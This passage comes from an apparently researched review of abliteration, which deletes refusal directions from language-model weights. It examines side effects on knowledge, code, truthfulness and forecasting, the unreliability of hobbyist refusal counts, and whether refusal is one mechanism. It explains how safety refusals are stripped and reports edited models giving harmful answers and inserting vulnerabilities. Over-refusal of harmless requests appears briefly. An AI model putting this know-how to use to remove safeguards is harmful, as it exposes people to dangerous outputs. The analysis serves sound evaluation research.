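Refusal fell in all four models, though the edited versions of Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-2-32B also lost a good deal of ability. Each figure comes from a single search, and two searches on the same model can easily differ by more than most of these drops. Even the 19.9-point drop in Gemma-4-31B is within the margin of about 25 points for a pair of searches. The result is credible because it matches the mathematical prediction and all four models moved in the same direction, which would happen by chance only one time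 in 16.

Normalisation may explain part of Gemma's resistance, perhaps half of what remained in Gemma-4-31B after the refined edit. It doesn't explain why the plain edit had no effect on that model. Young mentions reports that trace failed edits of Gemma 3 to a few very large activation values, which dominate the difference of means and distort the estimate of the direction. Young found similarly extreme values among the normalisation factors of both Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B, yet the plain edit had some effect on Gemma-2-27B. Nobody has tested why the two models responded differently.

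For OLMo, normalisation explains very little of the gap between the two models. After the refined edit, the newer model refused 61.4 points more than the older one, and correcting for normalisation reduced this only to 57.0 points. The remaining gap is too large to be due to chance in the search under either of Young's assumptions about how much searches vary. Both models have the normalisation step, so it could have caused the gap only by interfering much more with the edit to one model than with the edit to the other. Young did not make this correction for the plain edit or the edit that deletes several directions, and normalisation may explain more of the gap for those edits.

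The two OLMo models also differ in ways that nobody has ruled out as explanations. The newer one attends only to a limited stretch of recent text in three-quarters of its layers, and the Allen Institute changed the training. Young names Labunets's mechanism as one possible explanation but did not measure stable rank in either model. If that mechanism is responsible, the newer model was trained on refusals with more varied openings. The Allen Institute publishes its training data, so anyone could count the openings. If the refusals used for Olmo-3.1-32B begin as uniformly as those used for OLMo-2-32B, Labunets's mechanism is probably not the explanation.

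## What else changes when refusal is removed?

If refusal were a separate component in every model, removing it would make each model answer harmful requests and leave its other behavior unchanged. Serious side effects would suggest that refusal shares directions or weights with other functions, perhaps different ones in different models. But a clumsy edit can also cause side effects, so the most informative comparisons are between different edits of the same model.

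The formula for deleting a direction shows when to expect a side effect. Suppose that a function unrelated to refusal depends on how far an activation h extends along some other direction u. The edit changes that quantity from u·h to

u·h′ = u·h − (r̂·h)(u·r̂).

Nothing changes if u is at right angles to r̂ or if h has no component along r̂. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmless average was h = (2, 1) and r̂ was (0.6, 0.8), so r̂·h = 2. For u = (0.8, −0.6), u·r̂ is 0 and the quantity stays the same. For u = (1, 0), u·r̂ is 0.6 and the quantity falls by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. For u = (−1, 0), it rises by 1.2.

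This could produce opposite side effects in two models that refuse in the same way. Later layers aren't linear, so the formula shows where a side effect can start but not how large it becomes.

### Knowledge and common sense

Researchers often check for damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Editing hardly changes either score. Young's 2025 comparison includes scores before and after editing for three models, each edited with three direction-based tools. Across the nine edits, scores on the two tests changed by between −1.6 and +0.2 percentage points.

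Hadetskyi and colleagues found much the same in their survey of 24 models. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest MMLU loss, 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no other score moved by more than 0.006. They used only 25 questions per subject, and some of their models kept nearly all their refusals, so those models' unchanged scores don't show how removing refusal affects MMLU performance. But half of the 24 were in the most susceptible tier, and all of these except DeepSeek-V3 also lost almost nothing.

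*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 1,000 MMLU questions, first unmodified, then with the refusal direction deleted, and, as a control, with a random direction deleted instead. Deleting the refusal direction changed the score by less than a point in five of the models. In Qwen3-32B it lowered the score from 74.7% to 72.6%, while with a random direction deleted the score was 74.8%. On 1,000 questions, a drop of 2.1 points may be chance.

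These results suggest that refusal is largely separate from factual recall in several unrelated model families. However, the tests require very little writing. The six models in the control experiment had at most four tokens to give the letter of an answer. An edit could change a model's probabilities considerably without changing which of the four letters was most likely.

### Mathematics and code

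Larger losses have appeared on tests that require longer answers, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps of arithmetic. The table gives the changes Young (2025) found, in percentage points. The searching tool is the one that automatically tries many versions of the edit.

| Model | Original score | Searching tool | Second tool | Third tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
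| DeepSeek-7B | 44.58% | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.52% | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.89% | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so two scores must differ by roughly 3.6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Yi's loss of 18.81 points far exceeds that threshold, but its gain of 1.51 could easily be due to chance. The searching tool's average loss of 7.81 points falls to 2.31 when Yi is excluded.

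Young suggests that the parts of a model that handle mathematics may overlap with those that handle refusal. But all three tools started from the same Yi model, so if removing refusal necessarily damaged its arithmetic, the other two tools should have damaged it too. The large loss is therefore better evidence about that one tool's edit than about how Yi refuses.

That argument is incomplete because Young didn't count the refusals left by the other two tools. Those tools may have preserved Yi's arithmetic because they removed little of its refusal behavior. The searching tool left 25 refusals per 100 harmful requests, so its edit was damaging but not especially thorough.

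Young's 2026 study of release pairs measured both refusal and ability in every edited model. It used five ability tests: GSM8K, a harder version of MMLU, an instruction-following test (IFEval), and two programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP). Across the 42 edited models in the main comparison, the average change over the five tests ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. Changes of one or two points on a single test are too small to distinguish from noise.

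Some individual scores fell further. OLMo-2-32B lost 13.2 points on MBPP after the optimisation-based edit, and Gemma-4-31B lost 8.4 points on the same test after the edit that deletes several directions. Losses of this size can be hard to see in an average over five tests.

Young's version of the refined single-direction edit, adjusted for normalisation, caused the worst losses. It lowered average scores by 8.1 points for OLMo-2-32B and 21.4 for Gemma-4-31B. Gemma lost 53.0 points on HumanEval, 33.6 on MBPP, and about 10 on each of the knowledge and instruction tests. Those four losses account for almost all of its average drop, so its school mathematics score must have barely changed. School mathematics had been the most fragile ability in 2025, but given this result, there is little reason to think that refusal is specially connected with arithmetic in every model.

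The results for Gemma-4-31B also show that an edit that removes more refusals does not necessarily do more damage to a model's abilities. The optimisation-based edit removed far more of the model's refusals than the adjusted edit did, yet lowered its scores by at most 4.2 points on average. The model therefore did not have to lose what the adjusted edit destroyed in order to stop refusing. The public copies that refused less than Young's best versions support this, because they also kept almost all of their tested abilities.

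### Why a low divergence was no guarantee

Young's limit of 0.1 on first-token KL divergence did not prevent large losses in ability, since the two most damaging edits both met it. Across 56 modified models, Young found a rank correlation of −0.03 (95% interval −0.29 to +0.24) between this divergence and the change in ability, where 0 means no relation and −1 would mean that ability always fell as divergence rose.

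His 2025 figures show the same problem on a small scale. The searching tool's edit of DeepSeek-7B had a divergence of only 0.043 but lowered the model's mathematics score by 4.47 points, while its edit of Mistral-7B had a divergence of 0.317 and lowered the score by 0.15 points.

One reason is that the measure stops after the first token, while small errors can accumulate over a long answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model always produces the right next token in a 200-token program and the edited model does so 99% of the time. The divergence at any one token is then

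1 × ln(1 / 0.99) ≈ 0.01,

a tenth of Young's limit. The chance that all 200 tokens are right is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

An edit could pass the divergence check easily and still ruin most of the code the model writes, though not every wrong token would break a real program.

Young computed the first-token figure on general harmless requests, so it could easily miss damage confined to code. A reply may also begin in much the same way whether or not the model can still solve the problem.

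Divergence over whole responses was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of −0.48 and an interval from −0.66 to −0.24. The correlation is still only moderate, so a large change can be harmless and a small one harmful. Finding out whether an edited model can still program therefore requires testing it on programming tasks.

### A loss that a more careful edit did not remove

Editors want some of the side effects. Chat models wrongly refuse some harmless requests, and Young found significantly fewer of these refusals in 41 of his 42 edited models. The exception was Gemma-4-31B after the plain edit, which also failed to reduce its refusals of harmful requests.

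*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) describes an edit that eliminated refusals on a set of safe requests and reduced the share of summaries that judges flagged as sanitised from 12.3% to 3.7%. The model's scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and IFEval changed by at most one point, but its score on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, fell by 7.1 points. The edit also greatly weakened the model's refusal of harmful requests, whose success rate rose from 14.5% to 55.5%.

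Arditi and colleagues had also found that scores fell more consistently on TruthfulQA than on other tests. Poor editing might explain such losses, as it probably explains Yi's loss in mathematics. One practitioner tested this on Qwen3.5-27B after noticing that a popular edited copy had lost several points. He expected a more carefully chosen refusal direction to eliminate about three-quarters of the loss.

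It mostly remained. On one version of TruthfulQA, the popular copy scored 7.02 points below the original and the more careful one 6.16 points below, so better selection recovered only

(7.02 − 6.16) / 7.02 ≈ 12%

of the loss. On the other version, the losses were 5.75 and 5.02 points. The practitioner concluded that about 88% of the cost was intrinsic to abliterating this model.

That conclusion is too strong. The careful edit also removed more refusal, leaving no refusals on 39 harmful requests, compared with seven for the popular copy. If the loss grows as more refusal is removed, a careful edit that stopped at seven refusals might have caused a smaller loss, and poor implementation would then explain more than 12%. Both edits also deleted a single difference-of-means direction, so the loss they share might come from that kind of edit rather than from removing refusal.

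Still, this drop is better evidence of overlap than Yi's loss in mathematics, because it persisted when the edit changed. The overlap is also plausible because TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, on which a cautious model may do better. Removing caution could lower the score even if the model lost no knowledge. The practitioner tested only one model and nobody has reviewed the result, so it can't show that every model has the same overlap.

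### Willing but not able

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, separated willingness from ability in three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of coding models. They asked each model to introduce a common database vulnerability into each of 70 safe Python programs. They wanted to produce examples for training software that detects such flaws.

The researchers repeated every request three times, before and after an edit that deletes several directions. Three automatic scanners looked for the flaw in the resulting programs, and two of the researchers checked everything any scanner flagged. The table gives average percentages.

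| Model and programs | Refused before | Refused after | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, longer programs | 0.0 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 25.0 |
| 3B, shorter programs | 6.7 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| 7B, longer programs | 73.3 | 0.0 | 21.7 | 90.0 |
| 7B, shorter programs | 4.7 | 0.0 | 94.0 | 89.3 |
| 14B, longer programs | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| 14B, shorter programs | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.7 |

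The unedited 14B model refused every request, so its behaviour didn't show whether it could do the task. After the edit, it usually succeeded. The 3B model rarely refused even before the edit, and the edit gave it no new skill. Its failures included copying the safe program with an added comment and changing the wrong part of the code.

The 7B model's results on longer programs suggest that it already had the ability it showed after the edit. Before the edit, it answered 26.7% of the requests and succeeded on 21.7% of all requests, or about 81% of those it answered. After the edit, it answered all of them and succeeded on 90%. The comparison is imperfect because the requests it originally accepted may not have been typical.

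Carleo and colleagues also report that over 93% of the edited models' programs had valid syntax, even though their outputs had a KL divergence of about 1.4 to 1.6 from the originals. A large divergence therefore doesn't always mean broken output. But a program with valid syntax can still do the wrong thing, and the researchers didn't test whether the programs still worked. They had also rejected and redone any edit that produced implausible code, which partly explains the high rate of valid syntax.

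The evidence covers one model family, one kind of flaw and one programming language. Within those limits, the main finding is convincing, because the 3B model failed with or without the edit. The finding also agrees with failspy's experience with Phi-3.

Young found that larger models, too, do not always give harmful help when they comply. A second classifier rated as harmful 75.1% of the edited models' responses that his judge did not count as refusals. He also cites an experiment in which deleting one direction raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but raised the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

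After editing, the 3B model gave useful harmful answers far less often than the 14B model, but its refusal was no harder to remove. Researchers who compare models by how often they give such answers can therefore mistake a lack of ability for resistance to the edit.

### Changes in decisions with nothing to refuse

Tests of ability can miss a change in what a model tends to choose. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Aleksander Fafuła, an independent researcher, looked for such a change by giving models briefings and debate transcripts about companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and asking whether each share would rise or fall over the following weeks. Skill could hardly help with this task, so a consistent difference between the answers of a model and its abliterated copy would show a difference in inclination.

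He tested a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model, both mixtures of experts, with edited copies published by one hobbyist account. Each of the four versions judged 60 shares in each of 18 weeks, five times over, which makes

4 × 60 × 18 × 5 = 21,600 decisions.

None of the versions refused.

| Change after editing | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise, percentage points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
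| Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the case against its own decision, words | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. Both edited models were more optimistic than the originals. A rising market can't have caused the difference, because each edited model and its original faced the same market. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

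Qwen's stated confidence rose substantially, while Gemma's fell by less than a hundredth of the scale. The formula with u and r̂ shows that opposite shifts don't require different refusal mechanisms. Fafuła proposes checking how each model's refusal direction aligns with directions for optimism and caution, but he has not done so.

General damage is an unlikely explanation. Every version produced correctly formatted answers, and the edited Qwen followed the other instructions tested as well as the original did. The edited Gemma named a specific event or price that would change its answer in 85% of its responses, compared with 95% for the original.

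Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported only one as registered, that optimism would rise. A second prediction was that the original models would state low confidence more often than the edited ones. He had defined low confidence as 0.45 or less, but no version gave more than 0.2% of its answers in that range. After seeing the data, he tried a threshold of 0.60. The share of low-confidence answers was then 16% in the original Gemma and 30% in the edited one, the opposite of what he had predicted.

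The third prediction was that the edited models would use fewer words of doubt. Words such as "risk" and "uncertainty" became rarer in both models, while concessions such as "although" became more common. The combined total rose in Gemma and fell in Qwen. The result depends on which words are counted, and Fafuła chose the list after the run despite having promised to choose it beforehand, so he rightly treats the result as exploratory.

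Other changes to his plan matter less. He analysed individual decisions instead of combining each set of five, but took the cautious step of allowing for similarities between decisions made in the same week. He decided to add 40 mid-sized companies partly because of a Gemma run that he later discarded, as the edited model's files were faulty, but the replacement run met the same condition for adding them. He also corrected a mistaken start date.

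The rise in optimism is therefore well supported for these two pairs of models on this task, but it is weaker evidence of a universal side effect. If an edit shifted each model's optimism up or down at random, the two shifts would match half the time. Both abliterated copies came from an account whose exact procedure isn't public, and Fafuła had no copies with a random direction deleted, which would have shown whether any similar disturbance makes a model more optimistic. The task was also in Polish and gave the models only one role, a fund's research director.

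*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes a random-direction control and covers five models from different families: Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, Yi and Mistral's Ministral. The researchers added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and measured how well the model detected it. They subtracted false alarms from correct detections, so a general tendency to answer "yes" would not improve the score.

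Partly removing the refusal direction improved detection in all five models, while removing a random direction usually did not. Each model's largest gain ranged from 14.6 points in Olmo-3.1-32B to 58.2 in Gemma 3 27B. These are the best results among many combinations of layer and strength, so they overstate the typical effect. At one fixed strength, the average gain reached 32.9 points in one model but was negligible in Olmo.

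This side effect is an improvement, which general damage would not normally produce. It appeared in several model families, which suggests that their refusal directions have something in common beyond refusal. Perhaps training that teaches models to refuse also teaches them to deny noticing anything unusual in their own activations. But the researchers altered the models as they ran instead of editing their weights, and the effect was very uneven. The result is a reason to look for shared functions along the refusal direction, but it is not enough to show that the same computation produces refusal in all five models.

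## How far do community reports count as evidence?

Hobbyists who publish an edited model usually describe it on its download page, in terms such as "3 refusals in 100, no loss". Controlled studies have covered only a few dozen models, so for most of the others a line like this is the only evidence that the edit worked. To believe it, a reader has to assume that someone counted the refusals sensibly, that the result wasn't luck, that the maker didn't select it from many failed attempts, and that the file is labelled correctly. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and someone has measured the size of the error for most of them.

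### Counting the refusals

The refusal count depends on which phrases the program looks for. In Young's 2025 check, compliance was 72.2% when the list included general words such as "illegal" and "unethical", which also appear in responses that comply. Without those words, compliance on the same 900 responses was 96.8%. A model page could therefore have reported either about 28 or about 3 refusals per 100 for the same responses.

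The shorter list's 96.8% is close to the classifier's 95.7%, but this gives the list little support because the two mostly flagged different responses as refusals. Of the 900 responses, the list flagged 29 and the classifier flagged 39, with only 11 in common. The percentages are close because most of the disagreements cancelled out in the totals.

Researchers therefore also compare labels one response at a time. Cohen's κ (kappa) measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

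κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned its usual number of refusal labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

In his study of release pairs, Young compared a keyword count over the whole response with the judge WildGuard. On the ten unedited models they agreed about 92% of the time, where chance would give 70%, so

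κ = (0.92 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.73.

On the 32 edited models in the four main pairs they agreed about 72% of the time, where chance would give 53%, so

κ = (0.72 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.40.

Keyword counts thus track the judge fairly well until someone edits the model, which is when hobbyists use them.

On the eight public copies that Young tested, κ was only 0.18. By keywords these copies refused 22.9% of the harmful requests, and by the judge 6.4%. Of about 1,780 responses with a stock phrase, the judge called only about 300 refusals. It also found nearly 200 refusals among the responses without one. (κ tends to be low when one label is rare, as refusal was here, so the raw counts are the better guide.)

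Much of the disagreement comes from long answers, where disclaimers containing stock phrases tend to appear late. When the program read only the first 100 tokens, the keyword figure for the public copies fell from 22.9% to 17.3%. Averaged across Young's 42 edited models, the 100-token count was within half a point of the judge's figure, but for individual models it was off by an average of 7.0 points, in either direction.

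Keyword counts can also be off by far more. Young cites an unreviewed public comparison in which keyword matching counted 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests and a judge counted more than 33. If the judges were right in both cases, keyword matching greatly overstated refusal on the public copies and greatly understated it in this comparison, so a reader can't correct a model page's figure by adjusting it in one direction.

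The judges may be wrong too. Neither of Young's studies checked its raters against human labels on edited models. Xie and colleagues had people label responses, most of them from unedited models. WildGuard agreed with those labels more than keyword matching did (κ of 0.61 versus 0.37), but less than other judges, fine-tuned for the task, which reached about 0.81. Young also cites a hand audit in which a judge misclassified answers with disclaimers as refusals.

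Young suggests that people label 100 of the responses on which the raters disagree, for each release pair, and 50 on which they agree. If the error rate among the 100 were about 10%, its margin would be

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) ≈ 0.06,

or 6 points either way. This is a modest amount of work, and it would show which rater to trust on edited models.

The choice of requests can also make a correct count misleading. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, the hobbyist comparison of 23 releases of one small Google model, used 400 requests, 100 of which asked for copyrighted text. The original model complied with all 100 of these but only about 8% of the other 300, or 30.8% overall. One edited release complied with 44% of those 300 and 58% overall. Including requests that the original never refused makes any edited copy look more compliant, and readers can't detect this when a page gives no figure for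 the original.

### Luck and selection

Even if every response were rated correctly, 3 refusals in 100 requests would give only a rough estimate of the refusal rate. If the requests were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.0% to 8.5%.

The search for the edit is a larger source of variation. An automated tool makes many random choices, which depend on a starting number called a seed. When Young repeated his searches on the small Qwen pair with a second seed, residual refusal changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. In all ten cases, the change was too large to be explained by the sample of requests. Three of the second runs also used a smaller batch size because the first setting ran out of memory. A count may therefore be accurate for the published file but poorly predict the result of using the same method again.

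A community-reported refusal rate may not hold on other requests or when someone else repeats the method. The page for one public abliterated copy of Qwen3.8-27B reports 0 refusals in 100, but the copy refused 26.4% of Young's 972 test requests. The zero may have been a correct keyword count on the requests that guided the edit, but it was not the copy's refusal rate on harmful requests in general. Young also ran the same optimisation-based method twice with the same default settings, and the best versions he was willing to accept gave 59 and 63 refusals in 100. Part of that gap may be because he accepted only versions that diverged little from the original model.

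Choosing the best of many versions produces this kind of optimism automatically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hobbyist makes 20 versions of an edit, that each would refuse 8% of all harmful requests, and that their scores on 100 requests vary independently. A single version has a chance of about 3.7% of scoring three refusals or fewer. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − 0.963²⁰ ≈ 0.53.

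The hobbyist then publishes that version with its score of 3. Real versions resemble one another, which weakens the effect, but a typical automated search tries more than 20 versions.

Testing on new requests removes this bias, because those requests weren't used to choose the edit. It can also change which edit looks best. Young ranked the editing methods 12 times, each time on one model and one seed. The method with the fewest refusals on the search requests was also the best on new requests in only seven of the 12 rankings.

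Testing on a well-known benchmark doesn't guarantee that the requests differ from those used to edit the model. Young compared the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, with the popular public collection that had guided his edits, and found 11 exact matches and 6 close ones. He flagged these and reported results with and without them. Model pages rarely give enough detail for a reader to check for such overlap and recalculate the results without it.

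Selective publication is harder to correct for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that editing works in nine out of ten attempts on one model family and three out of ten on another, and that hobbyists upload only the successes. Every public release from both families then works, so the releases don't show that one family is harder to edit, and nobody can recover that difference without a count of abandoned attempts.

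In a study with fixed rules, failures stay in the results. For example, when the plain edit failed on Gemma-4-31B, Young reported the failure and published the file with the others.

### Is the file what its label says?

Abliterlitics compared the weights of all 23 releases with the original's and found that not all the labels were accurate. Its summary lists four releases as not abliterated. Two are copies that their makers fine-tuned on text generated by other models. A third has an edit aimed at hedging (avoiding a clear position) instead of refusal. The fourth is described as derived from an "uncensored" model, but it gave harmful answers to 123 of the 400 requests, the same number as the original.

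Elsewhere on the same page, Abliterlitics rules out every model with changes in about 40% or more of its tensors, which excludes eight releases. Three models are on both lists. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since some of the eight do refuse much less than the original. But anyone who accepted all 23 labels would have counted as abliterated at least one model that refused no less than the original, and might have concluded that Gemma was resistant to abliteration.

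Some of the 23 releases were also duplicates, so at most 21 were different models. Abliterlitics found one pair with identical weights and another pair so close that it treats them as the same model. It lists two more groups as "identical", but the makers of the models in each group only changed the same tensors, not to the same values.

The identical pair also shows how reliable the measurements are. One copy gave harmful answers to 397 of the 400 requests and the other to 394. Abliterlitics describes this as "different safety", which can't be right if the weights are the same. The difference must come from something else, such as rounding in the hardware, an accompanying file or inconsistent judging. Differences of less than a percentage point between releases in this comparison are therefore not evidence that their safety differs.

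Files other than the weights can change the results too. A chat template is a file that sets how a program formats its instructions and the user's message for the model. For the betting experiment in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła downloaded an edited Gemma model that came with an outdated template. The template wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and quotation marks and turned the line breaks into visible code. The original and edited models therefore received different text, which could have caused any difference in their answers.

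Fafuła noticed the fault when he compared the exact text each model received. He threw out the edited model's run and repeated it with the original model's template. The shift towards optimism was stronger in the new run, so the fault seems to have hidden part of a real effect. A fault like this might just as easily produce a false effect in another study.

Fafuła's earlier pilot did produce a misleading result. It compared an original and an edited model that different programs had compressed. When he asked the same question five times, the answers disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5–9% in the later, uncompressed experiment. Fafuła attributes this instability to noise from compression combined with a more complicated prompt, so the pilot doesn't show the effect of compression alone. The pilot's main finding, that abliteration removes a model's doubt, did not hold up in that form.

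A hobbyist who compares a compressed edited copy with the full-size original measures the combined effect of the edit and the compression. This problem is probably common, because more than half of the releases that Sokhansanj collected include compressed files.

Preparing an edited model for publication can also alter the edit. To produce the final file for an optimisation-based edit, Young's program had to refit the edit from saved settings. Refitting changed the refusal count by 5 to 9 in 100 on a different type of graphics processor, but by at most 2 on the original machine. Seven of the 23 Gemma releases lacked some of the original model's tensors. Abliterlitics copied the missing tensors from the original before testing and considers the repair harmless, but its scores for those seven releases apply to the repaired files.

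### What "no loss" rests on

Makers often cite the KL divergence to support a claim of little or no damage. Abliterlitics recalculated this figure for ten releases whose pages gave one. One page gave 0.0006, but the project measured 0.0536, about 89 times as much. The figures on the other nine pages were too high, by factors from 2.8 to 33, so the makers weren't generally understating the damage. Most of the gaps probably arose because older versions of a popular tool used different harmless requests. Figures from two pages are comparable only if both makers calculated them the same way, and few pages include the method.

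Makers can also choose which ability tests to run and report. The one release that refused none of the 400 requests scored within about half a point of the original model on school mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. But it lost 4.4 points on following instructions and 8.1 on one version of TruthfulQA. Its maker could have run only the first two tests, reported the scores accurately, and claimed that the model had lost no ability.

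Download counts don't show how well a release works. The most downloaded of the 23 releases had 796,331 downloads, about 14 times as many as the next. This release, the one with 381 edited tensors, gave harmful answers to only 72% of the requests and scored 20.9 points lower than the original model in mathematics. People may download a model because its maker is well known or because of the story that comes with it.

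Abliterlitics is also an unreviewed community report, and it had similar problems. Its first KL figures were wrong by a factor of about 600 because they compared the edited models with outdated results from the original model. In one run, the unedited model seemed to return 108 empty responses, which turned out to be connection failures. The project found these errors, repeated the work and published an account of what went wrong. This makes the large differences it reports more believable, but doesn't replace an independent check.

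### Why hobbyists are often right all the same

Despite these faults, most of the 23 Gemma releases did what their makers intended. Fourteen gave harmful answers to more than 85% of the requests, while the original model did so for 30.8%. Most of that difference would remain even after allowing generously for the judge's errors.

Hobbyists have also been ahead of researchers, as with the four public copies that refused less often than Young's best edits of the same models. The refined single-direction edit, which did far better than the plain one on Qwen2.5-32B, also came from the community, and Young notes that its improvements are still documented mainly in blog posts. Its developers had evidently learned something real about these models, whatever the quality of their published rates.

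Their claims are also unusually easy to check. The modified model is public, and the original usually is too, so anyone with a suitable computer can run both without the maker's cooperation. A wrong number on a model page matters less when others can correct it.

### What each kind of claim needs

Community reports can most easily support the claim that somebody has edited a particular model so that it refuses much less. One working file is enough, even if other attempts failed and went unpublished or the search that produced it was lucky. Errors in counting refusals matter only if they are large enough to account for most of the drop. The Qwen copy with the false count of zero refusals still supports the claim, because it refused 26.4% of requests while the original refused 89.9%.

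The main risk to this claim is that the file is mislabeled. A report should identify the edited file and the exact version of the original, and give results for both on the same harmful requests with the same template and settings. A small test is enough to expose an unedited file, though not to estimate a refusal rate. Fafuła checked his labels with six sensitive requests. The originals refused all or nearly all of them, and the edited copies refused at most 17%.

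Showing how much refusal remains takes more evidence than showing that refusal fell. The test requests should number in the hundreds, come from more than one source and have played no part in choosing the edit. The report should state the original model's refusal rate on the same requests, the phrase list or judge used to identify refusals, and how much of each response the rater read. People should also have labelled a sample of the responses. The report should say whether the model file was compressed, how the program picked each token, and how many versions the maker tried. Few model pages meet most of these conditions. Without these details, "3 refusals in 100" is reasonable evidence that the edited model refuses far less than the original, but not that it refuses about 3% of harmful requests.

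One person's failed attempt can't show that a model family resists editing, because the edit itself may have been bad. For example, the plain edit failed on Gemma-4-31B, but the optimisation-based one worked. Young recommends that an audit use at least one edit of each class, two or more seeds for each, more than one limit on divergence, at least two judges, and tests of ability. A second seed roughly doubles the computing time for the search, which is manageable when a direction-based search takes minutes. The same edit should also have worked on a comparable model, and a claim about a whole family requires testing several of its members. A hobbyist's report of failure is still a good reason to run such an audit, particularly if others fail independently.

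Measuring residual refusal, however accurately, can't show whether a model no longer recognises harm or still recognises it but no longer acts on it. To support a claim about either mechanism, a report has to include measurements of the activations before and after the edit, and a control such as deleting a random direction of the same size. It should also state in advance what each proposed mechanism predicts.

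## Does removing one direction show that refusal is one mechanism?

The argument from successful abliterations to a universal refusal mechanism has four steps:

1. Someone deletes one direction from a model, and the model stops refusing.
2. So the model's refusals depend on that direction.
3. So the direction carries a single mechanism that produces all the refusals.
4. The same edit works on many models, so they all refuse by the same mechanism.

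If general damage to the model can't explain the change, we can reasonably conclude that refusal depends on the direction. The later conclusions need more support.

Several separate detectors can trigger refusal through one direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models refuse whenever an activation exceeds 3 units along r̂. In model A, a single harm detector adds 5 units for any harmful request. In model B, one detector adds 5 units for weapons, another for fraud and another for harassment. Deleting r̂ sets the activation along it to zero in both models, and both then answer everything. The edit gives the same result even though model B has three separate detectors and model A has one.

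In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of such a bottleneck in two Llama models and a Qwen model. The directions that separated harmful from harmless requests varied more across kinds of harm than the refusal directions did.

If a model still refuses after a direction is deleted, that result can also be misleading, because later layers may have compensated for the deletion. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "hydra" features, which stay dormant unless something suppresses earlier refusal features.

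### Cones of refusal directions

A model may also have many directions that each affect refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, using optimisation instead of averaging activations. Adding more of a direction had to make the model more likely to refuse, and deleting it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

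They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Take N directions b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another. Their cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N,

where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane. It contains (3, 1) but not (1, −1), because a negative amount of b₂ could work against refusal.

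Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The directions in a cone became less reliable as the cone gained dimensions, and this happened at fewer dimensions in the smaller Qwen models than in the larger ones.

A cone doesn't by itself rule out a single refusal direction. Suppose refusal depends only on how far an activation extends along r̂, and r̂ lies in the middle of the cone. Deleting one of the b's then removes only part of an activation that lies along r̂. If θ is the angle between b and r̂, that part is

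cos²θ = 1/N.

The deletion removes half of the activation's component along r̂ in a two-dimensional cone, but only a fifth in a five-dimensional one. Removing half could be enough to bring the component below the level at which the model refuses, so a single direction with a threshold could produce low-dimensional cones. This explanation is much less plausible for larger cones.

The b's are not necessarily separate mechanisms, even though they are at right angles. Deleting one direction v leaves an activation's extent along a perpendicular direction r unchanged at that point in the model, but later layers compute new values from the whole activation. If a later layer adds to r only when the activation extends far enough along v, then deleting v also reduces the activation's extent along r from that layer on. Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting either of two perpendicular refusal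 directions reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

They therefore used a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions are independent if deleting either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. They measure alignment by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

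Several directions came close to passing this test and still reduced refusal when deleted, though each further one had less effect than those before it. In a small Gemma model, deleting several together removed more refusal than deleting one, which suggests that they affect different parts of the process. But Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all of them towards the same example answers, which they generated with the ordinary refusal direction. They say this may have limited how well the search could find fully distinct mechanisms. An optimiser can also find a direction that affects refusal when deleted but plays little part in the model's ordinary refusals.

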